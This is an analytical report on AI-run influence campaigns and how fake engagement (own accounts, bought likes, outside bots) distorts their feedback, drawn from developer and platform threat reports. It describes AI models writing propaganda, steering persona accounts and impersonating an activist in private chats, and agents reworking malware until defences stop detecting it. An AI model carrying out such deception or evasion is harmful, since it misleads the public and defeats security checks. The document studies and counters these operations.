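# Fake engagement as a source of misleading feedback for AI-run influence operations

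## How influence campaigns use AI and what they could learn from

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Operators usually use social media accounts under invented names, websites that imitate local newspapers, and posts that pass for the views of ordinary citizens. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the operators include governments, state media, private firms that sell influence to clients, domestic political operatives and an opposition movement in exile. Before AI, campaigns relied on simple bots, human coordinators and "troll farms" (offices of people paid to post under false names). According to *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns, these earlier campaigns could repeat slogans and create artificial engagement but had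 clear limits. With language models, one operator can now produce thousands of posts in many languages, and in some campaigns software also picks which account posts, likes or replies.

How much a campaign gains from all that output depends partly on whether it can find out what works. Suppose a campaign wants the residents of a city to vote against a new tram line, and it runs thirty fake accounts that pose as residents. It posts on Monday that the tram will raise taxes and on Tuesday that the building work will ruin small shops. By the end of the week, the tax message has 60 likes and the shop message has 140, so the campaign drops taxes and writes ten more posts about shops. The like count is the campaign's feedback signal, a measurement it uses to decide what to do more or less of. The campaign's reasoning is sound as long as the likes come from real residents.

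### Who is behind a like

Engagement means the views, likes, shares, replies and follows that a post attracts. Platforms display these as totals, and a single total can combine engagement from four kinds of source. Authentic engagement comes from real people acting for themselves. Self-engagement comes from accounts the campaign controls, as when the thirty false residents like each other's posts. Purchased engagement comes from a seller, who supplies likes, views, followers or comments from fake, hijacked or paid accounts. Outside bot engagement comes from automated accounts that the campaign neither runs nor pays for, such as spam bots that reply to anything containing a popular word.

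Suppose the tram campaign's two totals broke down like this.

| Source of likes | Message about taxes | Message about shops |
|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 35 | 20 |
| The campaign's own accounts | 25 | 30 |
| Bought from a seller | 0 | 80 |
| Other people's bots | 0 | 10 |
| Total on display | 60 | 140 |

On these figures, the campaign has backed the wrong message. More residents liked the message about taxes, but the one about shops won because someone on the team had spent the week's budget for bought likes on it. Contamination is the part of a feedback signal that does not come from the people the campaign wants to influence. Here it is 25 of the 60 likes for taxes and 120 of the 140 for shops. The term covers slightly more than fake engagement. A like from a tram enthusiast in another country would be authentic, but it would also be contamination because that person has no vote in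 the city.

Engagement from a bought account is self-engagement if the buyer controls the account. Maor Sellek, co-founder of the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye, told the New York Times that the firm bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to AI agents (programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own), though only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Sellek described the work as defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns. Whatever the work's purpose, a comment from one of those accounts is self-engagement. With purchased engagement, the seller keeps the accounts and delivers only the responses. The source of fake engagement affects what a campaign can learn, because the campaign can in principle know what its own accounts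 did and knows roughly what it paid for, but has no record of other people's bots.

Public follower counts seldom come with a breakdown of who the followers are. The New York Times investigation, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), reported that one Iranian network of fake Americans had nearly 80,000 followers. That total cannot show how many of them were American voters.

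### Writing posts, running accounts, revising strategy

"AI-run" operations vary in how automated they are, and only some could learn anything without a person's help. They can be grouped into three degrees of automation.

In the simplest campaigns, AI writes the text and people do the rest. Anthropic's 2026 report gives an example from Kenya, where one operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to read like grassroots opinion. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mentions operators who use AI-generated personas to address diaspora communities in their own languages.

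An influence operation can produce text almost unattended without learning from its audience. Anthropic identified a single actor in a district of rural Bangladesh who wrote a program that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 fake headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. The output became audio and video, and a second program queued the videos on YouTube months in advance. Anthropic fairly called the operation semi-autonomous, but its account of the pipeline describes no step that measured how earlier videos had done. Queuing videos that far ahead also makes it hard to respond to an audience.

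At the next degree, AI chooses the actions of many accounts, including which should speak, to whom, and when to stay silent. The degree beyond that is the closed learning loop, in which software acts, measures the response and changes its next actions without a person deciding. The loop is easiest to see in a legitimate setting. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that publishes guides to technology, collects data on how the audience engages with each one, and keeps a file of rules that the next round of writing must follow. In the first round of analysis, one style of opening drew 1.83 times the baseline engagement, and the software made it the default. Later the software withdrew a different default, a narrative style of opening, after new measurements ranked it worst, and it recorded the withdrawal so that the old rule would not return. A human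 operator can override any rule. The designers treat engagement as evidence of demand for a topic and say that it does not measure whether anyone learned anything from the guides.

If a loop of that sort had used the tram campaign's like counts, the software would have added "post about shops" to its rules and banned posts about taxes. Nobody would have been able to remember that 80 of the likes were bought from a seller.

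It is not clear that influence operations have begun to learn from engagement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), an early paper with a much more alarmed tone, defines a malicious swarm partly by its ability to adapt in real time to engagement, and predicts that swarms "may become increasingly self-optimizing" by harvesting engagement data and user feedback. The closest real example so far is a set of campaigns that the New York Times reported in September 2026. American officials told the newspaper that agents built on freely downloadable Chinese models had handled every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages, and people who knew the campaigns also called them crude. That is a great deal of autonomy, but it does not show that the agents compared results and changed course. The same article quotes Meta on automated systems that "produce, adapt,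 and distribute content with minimal human intervention", but "adapt" could just mean adjusting a post for Instagram or for Spanish-speaking readers, which doesn't require learning from how earlier posts were received.

Outsiders can also disagree about how automated a campaign was. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), Meta describes 35 accounts posing as everyday Americans, whose operators shared anti-Republican memes and used AI to make some of the content. This is very probably the Iranian network from the New York Times investigation, where officials spoke of accounts that agents had generated. Meta describes AI helping with the writing, whereas the officials describe it running the accounts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks to African democracies, sensibly proposes measuring properties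 such as coordination and adaptation to feedback on a scale, since real operations will show them to different extents. It also suggests signs that people are still in charge, such as human editing of the machine's messages and a change in who does what after a platform removes accounts.

### The influence-as-a-service case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, released in spring 2025, gives the clearest published example of AI choosing the actions of many accounts. Anthropic had banned a customer who sold political influence to clients and ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had a persona with a definite political leaning. When the system found someone else's post, Claude decided whether a given persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, based on the client's political aims. If the persona was to comment, Claude wrote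 the comment in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

Investigators found at least four separate campaigns in the system, according to The Hacker News (2025), which drew on a longer version of Anthropic's findings. Their themes included the United Arab Emirates' appeal as a place to do business, energy security for European audiences, cultural identity for Iranian audiences, and the merits of certain Kenyan politicians. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm who the clients were.

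The case is strong evidence of AI in command of accounts but thin evidence of learning. Anthropic reported that the operation "engaged with tens of thousands of authentic social media accounts", meaning that its personas liked, shared and commented on real people's posts. That is the number of people the campaign approached, and Anthropic did not say how many of them answered or noticed. It did say that no content went viral, and that the operator had preferred a long, steady presence with moderate political views to a burst of attention.

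The operation kept a structured file on each persona, which Anthropic's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, said allowed "systematic tracking and updating of persona attributes, engagement history, and narrative themes". "Engagement history" could mean a log of what the persona had done, kept so that it would not contradict itself later. It could also include the responses the persona drew. The operation could learn from those responses only if a person or a system compared results and acted on the comparison. In Anthropic's account, Claude based its choices on the persona's politics and the client's objectives, not on results. Even the operation's most reactive behaviour, answering accusations of being a bot with humour and sarcasm, was a standing instruction from the operator.

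None of this rules out learning, but the published record does not show whether it happened. The operator may have reviewed the numbers every week and rewritten the instructions by hand, and fake likes can mislead a person doing that just as they can mislead software.

AI lets a campaign make a thousand attempts for what ten used to cost, but the campaign gains skill only if it can tell which attempts succeeded. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a case from computer intrusion where this was possible. A Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, kept reworking the software until it was no longer detected. The group got clear feedback from the defences it wanted to evade, so more attempts led to better tools. A political campaign, by contrast, wants to know whether people have changed their minds, but the feedback it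 gets is a like count that bots may have inflated. When developers looked into who had responded to such campaigns, they often found little beyond other fake accounts. How badly fake responses mislead a campaign depends on how they are distributed across the options it is comparing.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators also want to know whether a campaign worked, and they too see mostly engagement counts. Their standard tool for getting round this problem comes from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo, who then led investigations at the network analysis firm Graphika, observes that even the people who run influence operations find their impact hard to measure, and that outsiders usually lack reliable information on what an operation was trying to achieve. The scale therefore measures how far the material has travelled,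 using only what an outsider can observe and check from the moment a post goes up. In a short talk for the University of Michigan's *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, Nimmo explains the problems with using engagement statistics as a proxy for impact and reduces the scale to asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up.

The scale has six categories, and the tram campaign could reach all of them. It is in Category One while its posts circulate in one neighbourhood group on Facebook, which is one community on one platform. It reaches Category Two if that community shares the posts on several platforms, or if several communities, such as neighbours, shopkeepers and motorists, share them on one platform. Category Three requires both several platforms and several communities. In Category Four, the story spreads beyond social media and mainstream news outlets amplify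 it, as when the city's newspaper prints the claim about ruined shops. Category Five begins when a celebrity, a candidate or another high-profile person repeats it. The campaign reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as the council postponing the vote. Because Category Six reflects danger as well as spread, it also includes any operation that calls for violence.

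The scale helps guard against fake engagement because likes from a campaign's own accounts, however many, do not raise its category if the post never leaves the group where it started. But a campaign can still raise its category by spreading its material to new places itself. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on many channels across several platforms, though it said it had found no evidence of a wider audience beyond those accounts. A middle category can therefore reflect where a campaign, or accounts close to it, placed its posts. Categories Four and above usually require an outsider to act, but it still matters who owns the outlet. Anthropic gave a Category Four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose main outlet was a radio station. The station had listeners, but according to the investigative project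 All Eyes On Wagner, the Wagner mercenary group had created and funded it.

Brookings presents it as an advantage that analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. Others would call that a major omission. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that influence can only be assessed rigorously as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise, and treats platform metrics as intermediate variables. Its definition is surely right, but almost no investigator can meet that standard in the week a campaign comes to light. The scale was built for that week, when somebody has to decide how seriously to take the campaign.

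*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality but fits poorly with those that never sought wide exposure. Its main example is the influence-as-a-service case, after which Anthropic itself had called for additional measures centred on relationship building and integration into communities. The proposed replacement would cover one-to-one conversations between people and AI, and how far a persona has become part of a community. Operators who don't seek wide exposure would also need a different feedback signal, one that shows whether the same real people keep talking to their personas from month to month. A count of likes would not measure that, even if every like were genuine.

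## What AI developers' threat reports found about who responded

A platform can see which account gave each like, but it rarely publishes that record. When an operator asks a chatbot for fifty comments praising a politician, the AI developer has a record of both the request and the comments, and its investigators can search for the same sentences online. If the sentences appear under a video that the same operator posted, the investigators have found a campaign commenting on its own posts.

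An investigation usually begins with a suspicious account or a tip. Meta led OpenAI to two of the operations described below, and OpenAI led Anthropic to one. Investigators read what the account asked for and what the model wrote, then search for the text on social media and news sites. They check when the profiles that posted it appeared, how many followers they have, and whether they have ever done anything else. They have only the public counters for likes and views. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses visibility once an operation goes live and then depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

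Developers noticed self-engagement early. OpenAI's May 2024 report on influence operations included Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network that Meta has tied to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the replies to its posts came from the same network. Nimmo, who by then worked for OpenAI, said in remarks carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped that year's operators write more and translate better, but did not help them distribute the material credibly. Replies from an operation's own accounts don't solve that problem either, though they make a post look as if someone has read it.

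### Two campaigns that commented on their own videos

The best count of fake replies comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). "Sneer Review" is OpenAI's name for a network, probably Chinese, that produced short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. Typically one account, often apparently created for the purpose, posted on TikTok or X, and a string of other accounts replied. One of the network's TikTok videos falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI found 220 comments that the network had generated to go with the smear, while the video displayed 199. OpenAI concluded that most of the visible engagement was AI-generated.

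That is very likely right, although the two totals do not quite prove it. The network may not have posted all 220 comments, TikTok may have removed some, and real viewers may have written some of the 199. Finding the exact share would require matching the displayed comments one by one, and OpenAI published no such tally. As further evidence, OpenAI briefly mentions that the network also posted one of its TikTok videos on Facebook without adding AI-generated comments, and that copy received no comments at all. This is a single video, and perhaps hardly anyone saw it, since the network's two Facebook Pages had no followers. Still, it is the only case in these reports that shows what happened to the same material without the fake replies.

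The Facebook copy had more than 1,000 likes and 21 shares. OpenAI took the mismatch between the likes and the missing comments as a sign of inauthentic engagement. Elsewhere, two of the network's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from its main account typically had around 10,000 views each. Likes contain no text for the investigators to match. In an unrelated scam case in the same report, they found sellers charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes, a rate at which 25,000 would cost under $250. Nobody has shown that the network bought any likes, but a total that costs so little to fake is poor evidence of an audience.

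OpenAI placed Sneer Review at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, provided the engagement on X and TikTok was authentic, and said it would lower the rating if the likes and views turned out to be as fake as the comments. In principle, a campaign's own likes should not raise its rating, but OpenAI took Category Three to mean activity and engagement on several platforms, and its evidence of engagement was totals it distrusted.

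"High Five", from the same report, was the work of accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operation ran five TikTok channels that promoted President Bongbong Marcos and posted the same videos under different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then left short, cheerful comments written with ChatGPT. These accounts had posted no videos, followed nobody, and typically had zero to ten followers. OpenAI thought the comments may have been meant to make the channels look more popular than they were. It did not report what share of the channels' comments came from these accounts, so the case is good evidence of self-engagement but does not show that most of the engagement was fake.

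The company also had accounts commenting on Facebook, under news reports from mainstream outlets unconnected to the campaign. It generated several hundred comments for one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, which drew about 23,000 comments in total. None of the comments that OpenAI found on either platform had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none, although fake comments among so many others could in principle have attracted real replies.

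The channels' view counts are harder to interpret. Some videos had over 1 million views and others fewer than 100, a spread too wide for the channels' follower counts (6,000 to 12,000) to explain. TikTok's recommendation system might explain it, since it shows videos to people who do not follow the channel, but so might bought views on a few of the videos. An investigator cannot distinguish between these explanations using view counts alone, and OpenAI advised caution with all the figures because of the large number of fake comments that accompanied them.

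### Accounts that answered one another

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described "Trolling Stone", a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. People in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere generated short news items for Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and translated articles about the Rudnev case into Argentinian Spanish. Other accounts in the operation then generated comments, and OpenAI found that the operation had posted most of its comments in response to articles it had generated itself.

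OpenAI reported where the operation's comments went, but did not say that most comments on the articles were fake. If the operation wrote 100 comments and put 90 of them under its own articles, those articles might have had 95 comments in all or 900. Typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten responses of any kind, which suggests, though OpenAI did not report it, that the operation's comments were probably a large part of the total wherever they appeared.

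The main exception was a set of comments aimed at Rolling Stone Argentina, which had run an unflattering article about Rudnev. The operation's accounts complained about the article under the magazine's posts about music, where real fans were discussing a singer. OpenAI's screenshot of one thread shows a single reply to the campaign, "eh????"

OpenAI judged that Trolling Stone, like many operations before it, seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it. This fits the instructions that the user in Pakistan pasted into ChatGPT, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. OpenAI also connected the Pakistani activity to an actor for hire. People working to a quota have little reason to ask whether anyone in Argentina is persuaded, and the comment count they track is a record of their own output.

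OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) adds two Chinese cases. The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts posted comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Other accounts that had been spreading a false story about stolen ChatGPT user data reposted and interacted with them. OpenAI also found accounts from both groups quoting the same post within a few hours of each other. It checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared to be fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers. X seems to have suspended all of them on its own initiative, which gives OpenAI's judgement some independent support.

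This is the only case in these reports where investigators say they checked everyone who had responded to a post in a particular way, in this case by quoting it. It is less useful here because the post belonged to a verified user with no connection to the operation. For that user, the quotes were bot engagement from outside, mixed in with any real responses to the post. Most of the campaign's own posts drew little or no observable engagement.

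The other June 2026 case, "Data Center Bandwagon", spread the message that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. The operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. One of their work reports, prepared with ChatGPT's help, recommended a Facebook strategy of repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. It also recommended having the accounts interact with each other to spread their messages while still looking organic. A team that did both would be adding its own engagement to its test results. OpenAI does not report whether the tests took place, but the document is rare evidence that such operators at least intend to compare messages and adjust.

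Three of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report also involved manufactured responses. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran one of them, using about 70 invented news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic examined drew little observable engagement from real audiences. In the first few weeks, the network's page of news about the Democratic Republic of Congo became its most shared and most popular account. But Anthropic also reports that fake personas were following the network's accounts in those weeks, and that the vast majority of these personas were tied to the same country. The Congolese page may have been the most popular because it had the most fake followers. Anyone at the agency who compared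 the outlets by popularity could have concluded that Congolese readers were the most receptive.

In the Malaysian case, a technology company in Istanbul sold the use of a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, and boosting engagement totals was part of the service. Users could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The software also kept a running record of the likes and views its accounts generated for each target. For one senior official these figures were in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify. If the record was accurate, the operator had a figure for its own contribution, which the tram campaign lacked. Anthropic does not report anyone using it to work out how many real people had responded.

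Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the Kenyan operation that ordered tweets in batches of 50. It says the activity stayed entirely within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform and failed to reach or influence any real people. Its example is clusters of fake accounts commenting on posts about the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi. The claim goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic gives no count of responses, an outsider cannot show that no real person read a public tweet, and local influencers are presumably real people with real followers. It would have been safer for Anthropic to say that it saw no sign of response from outside the network.

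### Posts that drew almost nothing

Many of the cases that people cite as proof that bots are talking to bots show an absence of engagement, not fake engagement. Suppose the tram campaign's message about shops gets 40 replies, 35 of them from the campaign's own accounts. That total is misleading. If the message gets no replies, the count is accurate and nobody would take it for success. It is still not very helpful, because when every message gets zero replies, the campaign can't tell which one is the least bad.

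The clearest example of an operation that drew almost no response is STORM-2035, a network probably linked to Iran whose accounts posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. According to OpenAI, its typical tweets had between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, real or fake. "Uncle Spam", a Chinese operation that argued both for and against American tariffs, did only slightly better. Most of its posts on X had few or no likes or reposts. Its operators cared about the response, since they asked ChatGPT for the best times to post. They may have turned to a chatbot for general advice because their own results gave them so little to go on.

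Some of Uncle Spam's accounts had thousands of followers, but the followers hardly ever responded to anything, and OpenAI could not assess whether they were authentic. A hijacked account can come with unresponsive followers. In "VAGue Focus", a small Chinese network whose members posed as journalists and consultants, one X account had 17,000 followers. It was created in 2014 under a different name, tweeted for three days and then went quiet until mid-2024, which OpenAI considered typical of a hijacked account. The followers may have been bots or real people who chose to follow somebody else ten years earlier. In either case, their number does not measure interest in the campaign.

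The developers' usual phrase, "little authentic engagement", fits both a post that nobody answered and a post with 500 fake answers and three real ones. OpenAI applied roughly those words to "Helgoland Bite", a Russian campaign aimed at the 2025 German election. The campaign had 1,755 subscribers on Telegram and more than 27,000 followers on X, and a German-language website in the pro-Russian Pravda network regularly copied its posts word for word. OpenAI did not report who the followers were or how often they responded, so the posts may have drawn almost no responses, or many from fake accounts.

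### Where the larger audiences came from

The widest range of views for one batch of text comes from "Fish Food", an operation that OpenAI linked to Rybar. Rybar is a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the use of AI to write the tweets.

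The conclusion is reasonable but narrower than it sounds. AI wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship could not have explained a difference between them. The wording did vary, and an operator would want to know its effect. But each text was on a different account, so nobody can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the account. Follower counts don't fully explain the views either. The large account had about 25 views for every 100 followers and the small one about 7, a gap that could come from the wording, the timing, inactive followers or bought views. An operator who ranked the texts by views would mostly have been ranking the accounts, even if every view was real.

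Fish Food reached the top end of Category Three by posting through accounts that already had large followings. Other operations reached audiences through news outlets. "No Bell", a probably Russian operation in the same February 2026 report, had little success on Facebook, where its biggest Page had about 3,000 followers. But it placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. These placements put the operation at the low end of Category Four. The ChatGPT user also pasted in edits and detailed comments on the articles from someone they described as a manager. Fake likes could not affect this feedback, because it came from a person reviewing the work before publication.

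"Bogus Bylines", one of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), mainly placed articles in media outlets. The operators worked from Iran, apparently for a paying client. They invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to small outlets around the world, and got almost 100 published, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) describes the publishers as real media outlets. The Britain-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and has since removed their author pages.

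The same network also produced social media comments. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news* (2026) lists their themes as American aggression, Israel's unreliability as an ally and Iran's resistance to pressure. According to NPR's summary, OpenAI found that across the campaigns in its October report, placing stories in established outlets appeared to reach a wider audience than using fake social media accounts.

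An editor who accepts an article has responded to the campaign, and the campaign's own accounts cannot inflate the number of acceptances. Acceptances are therefore a more reliable guide to what works than likes, although they measure what the editors of small outlets will print, not what their readers come to believe. But publication does not always mean that an editor accepted the article. One of the invented authors appeared on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can post without an editor reviewing the text first, so only the operator had decided to publish.

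The Burke Institute network, often mentioned alongside these successes, only barely qualifies as one. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how Russian operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that presented Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Typical posts had few views and the official accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three, citing "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences".

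Fortune (2026) later found that the institute listed an author who didn't know the site was using her name, and experts who had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank. These findings don't show who was reading the site. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes the operation's reach as modest and cites OpenAI's rating, which is based partly on follower counts, though it is unknown who those followers were.

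According to Anthropic, the widest authentic reach among its nine cases came through state media, including FM and shortwave radio, satellite broadcasts and global television. Four people used Claude to write for Russian outlets such as Sputnik and RT. The published text that Anthropic could match to their work ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was read on air. Because these outlets already had audiences, the case shows that AI can write material for an established broadcaster, but not that it can attract an audience.

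One operation in Anthropic's report received many real replies in private chats. A group aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement copied an activist's Telegram account and had Claude hold live political conversations with his contacts, who were unaware of this as far as Anthropic knows. The operators then analysed roughly 51,944 archived messages from the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and could not confirm how much authentic engagement its public accounts drew. The private replies came from people the campaign wanted to reach, not bots, and these written answers gave the operators much richer feedback than a count of likes would have.

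### How many cases support which finding

The table sets out the responses and ratings for nine of the campaigns.

| Campaign | Reported by | Visible response | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | OpenAI, June 2025 | 199 comments on one video, probably most from the network; 25,000 likes on two videos, source unknown | Low Three, if likes and views are real |
| High Five | OpenAI, June 2025 | Comments from dozens of its own accounts; under 100 to over 1 million views | Two |
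| STORM-2035 | OpenAI, June 2025 | 150 to 350 views per tweet; no likes, shares or comments | One |
| Trolling Stone | OpenAI, February 2026 | Fewer than ten responses to a typical Facebook post | Low Four, for articles on news sites |
| Fish Food | OpenAI, February 2026 | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High Three |
| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | Little or none, apart from reposts by probably fake accounts | One |
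| Burke Institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low Three |
| LKM Company | Anthropic, September 2026 | Little from real audiences; over 250 commenting accounts of its own | Two |
| Kenyan tweets | Anthropic, September 2026 | Confined to fake accounts and local influencers | One |

AI developers' threat reports covered 22 influence operations from June 2025 to October 2026, excluding China's "cyber special operations" and Russia's "Dark Clark", which are known mainly from the operators' own documents. In two of the 22, Sneer Review and the Kenyan tweets, the developer concluded that fake accounts supplied most or all of the visible response. For Sneer Review, OpenAI had a comment count for only one video, and Anthropic published no count for the Kenyan tweets.

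In five more cases (High Five, Trolling Stone, Tech and Tariffs, LKM Company and the Malaysian platform), the developer found accounts manufacturing responses but did not say what share of the total came from them. Six others (STORM-2035, Uncle Spam, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite, Data Center Bandwagon and the Bangladeshi fake-news operation) showed little engagement, or no audience beyond the original accounts, and there is no evidence of who supplied any engagement they got. Another six probably reached outsiders, mostly through news outlets, broadcasters or accounts with large followings. In the last three, all reported by Anthropic, the amount of authentic engagement is unknown.

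Some of these classifications are debatable. Trolling Stone, for instance, also got articles onto Argentine news sites, so it could count among the operations that reached outsiders. The reports support quite well the claim that many campaigns fake some of their own engagement and that few attract much real engagement on social media. But under any reasonable classification, they don't strongly support the claim that campaigns mostly hear from fake accounts.

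### How far to trust the reports

The number of fake comments that a developer finds is usually a minimum. Investigators recognise a comment as fake when text matching shows that their own company's model wrote it, or when the account behind it looks suspicious. They can miss a comment that an operator typed by hand or generated with a competitor's model if the profile is convincing. Editing can also hide a match. Trolling Stone's operators removed the dashes from one ChatGPT article but otherwise published it almost unchanged, and OpenAI still recognised it. Heavier rewriting might have prevented that. Investigators can also mistake real comments for fake ones, since plenty of genuine people have no followers and a cartoon for a profile picture.

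Likes and views are a bigger gap in these reports, because an operator who uses phones or scripts to press the like button produces nothing for an AI developer to search for. OpenAI once caught a China-linked hacking group at an earlier stage, when one of its members was using ChatGPT to write code to make a fleet of Android phones post and like on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. OpenAI could see the code, but only the platforms have a record of which posts the phones went on to like.

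The campaigns in these reports may not be representative. A developer can catch only people who use its models, and an operator who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computers leaves no record on any developer's servers. Developers also tend to intervene early. OpenAI described Sneer Review as in its infancy, and Anthropic said that it had stopped LKM Company before the network could build an authentic audience. A network a few weeks old would have little authentic engagement even if it could have attracted more later, and self-engagement may matter most at the start, when nobody else is there to respond. On the other hand, Anthropic selects the most notable and novel cases for publication and says that they are not typical. That selection probably favours ambitious operations over feeble ones, which would bias the reports in the opposite direction from early intervention.

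A company that sells a language model would rather report that propagandists achieved nothing with it. OpenAI was also a target in the June 2026 cases, since one campaign attacked the data centres that its industry depends on and the other was connected to false claims about its product. That is a reason to be careful with its statement that the campaigns had no meaningful effect. But a company determined to minimise the impact of such campaigns would probably not have published Fish Food's 150,000 views or two Category Four ratings, or later given Dark Clark a Category Five, OpenAI's first, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports. Investigation teams also have some incentive to show that they are catching operations that matter. The factual observations, such as 220 comments generated and 199 displayed, are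 more dependable than the verdicts on impact, because an outsider with access to the same video could have checked the number displayed and a platform could check both numbers against its logs.

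## What platforms and outside researchers found about bots engaging with bots

Platforms have records that AI developers lack. Meta can see which account gave each like, what device and internet address that account uses, and which other accounts use the same ones. It also has advertisers' payment records. Its second threat report of 2026 mentions a Russian network aimed mainly at France that paid for its ads mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta can also see accounts that have not done anything yet. It acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store them until they looked old enough to use. Outsiders who search for suspicious posts would miss dormant accounts, which have no posts.

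Operators try to obscure these records. One Iranian network used proxy servers, which hide where a connection comes from, and clean devices, so that fewer of its accounts would share an IP address or a phone. Meta says it still identified the networks in the report through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, none of which depends on how convincing the AI's writing is.

Outside researchers have to infer who is behind an account from what it does in public. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, suspected a Chinese origin for one network on X partly because X's location feature placed several accounts in Hong Kong. FDD (2026) also noticed that the accounts were most active during business hours in China. In a network that The Insider described, a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, faster than a person can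 type. Data for this kind of work has become harder to get. Menczer writes in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that his team at Indiana University found a large AI botnet in 2023, shortly before Elon Musk ended free academic access to X's data.

### What Meta reported about the networks it removed

Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a Romanian network of 658 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and two Instagram accounts. The accounts posed as locals interested in sport, travel or local news, and commented on posts by politicians and news organisations. Meta found that most of these comments received no engagement from authentic audiences. An outsider could have counted the likes on each comment, but only Meta could tell whether they came from real people.

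Meta's "majority" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent. Meta did not say whether the network's accounts liked one another's comments, so the finding shows that real people mostly ignored the comments but does not show that bots responded to them. The network spent about $177,000 on advertising, and about 18,300 accounts followed its Pages. Meta says it removed the operation before it had built an audience among authentic communities, so either many of those followers were fake or Meta did not consider them much of an audience.

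Fake accounts in an Iranian network covered by the same report did comment on the network's own posts. Meta thought this was probably meant to make the posts look more popular than they were. About 44,000 accounts followed the network's Pages and 63,000 followed its Instagram accounts, although it had spent only $70 on ads and Meta again said it had not yet built an authentic audience. Meta knows who those followers were but published only the totals.

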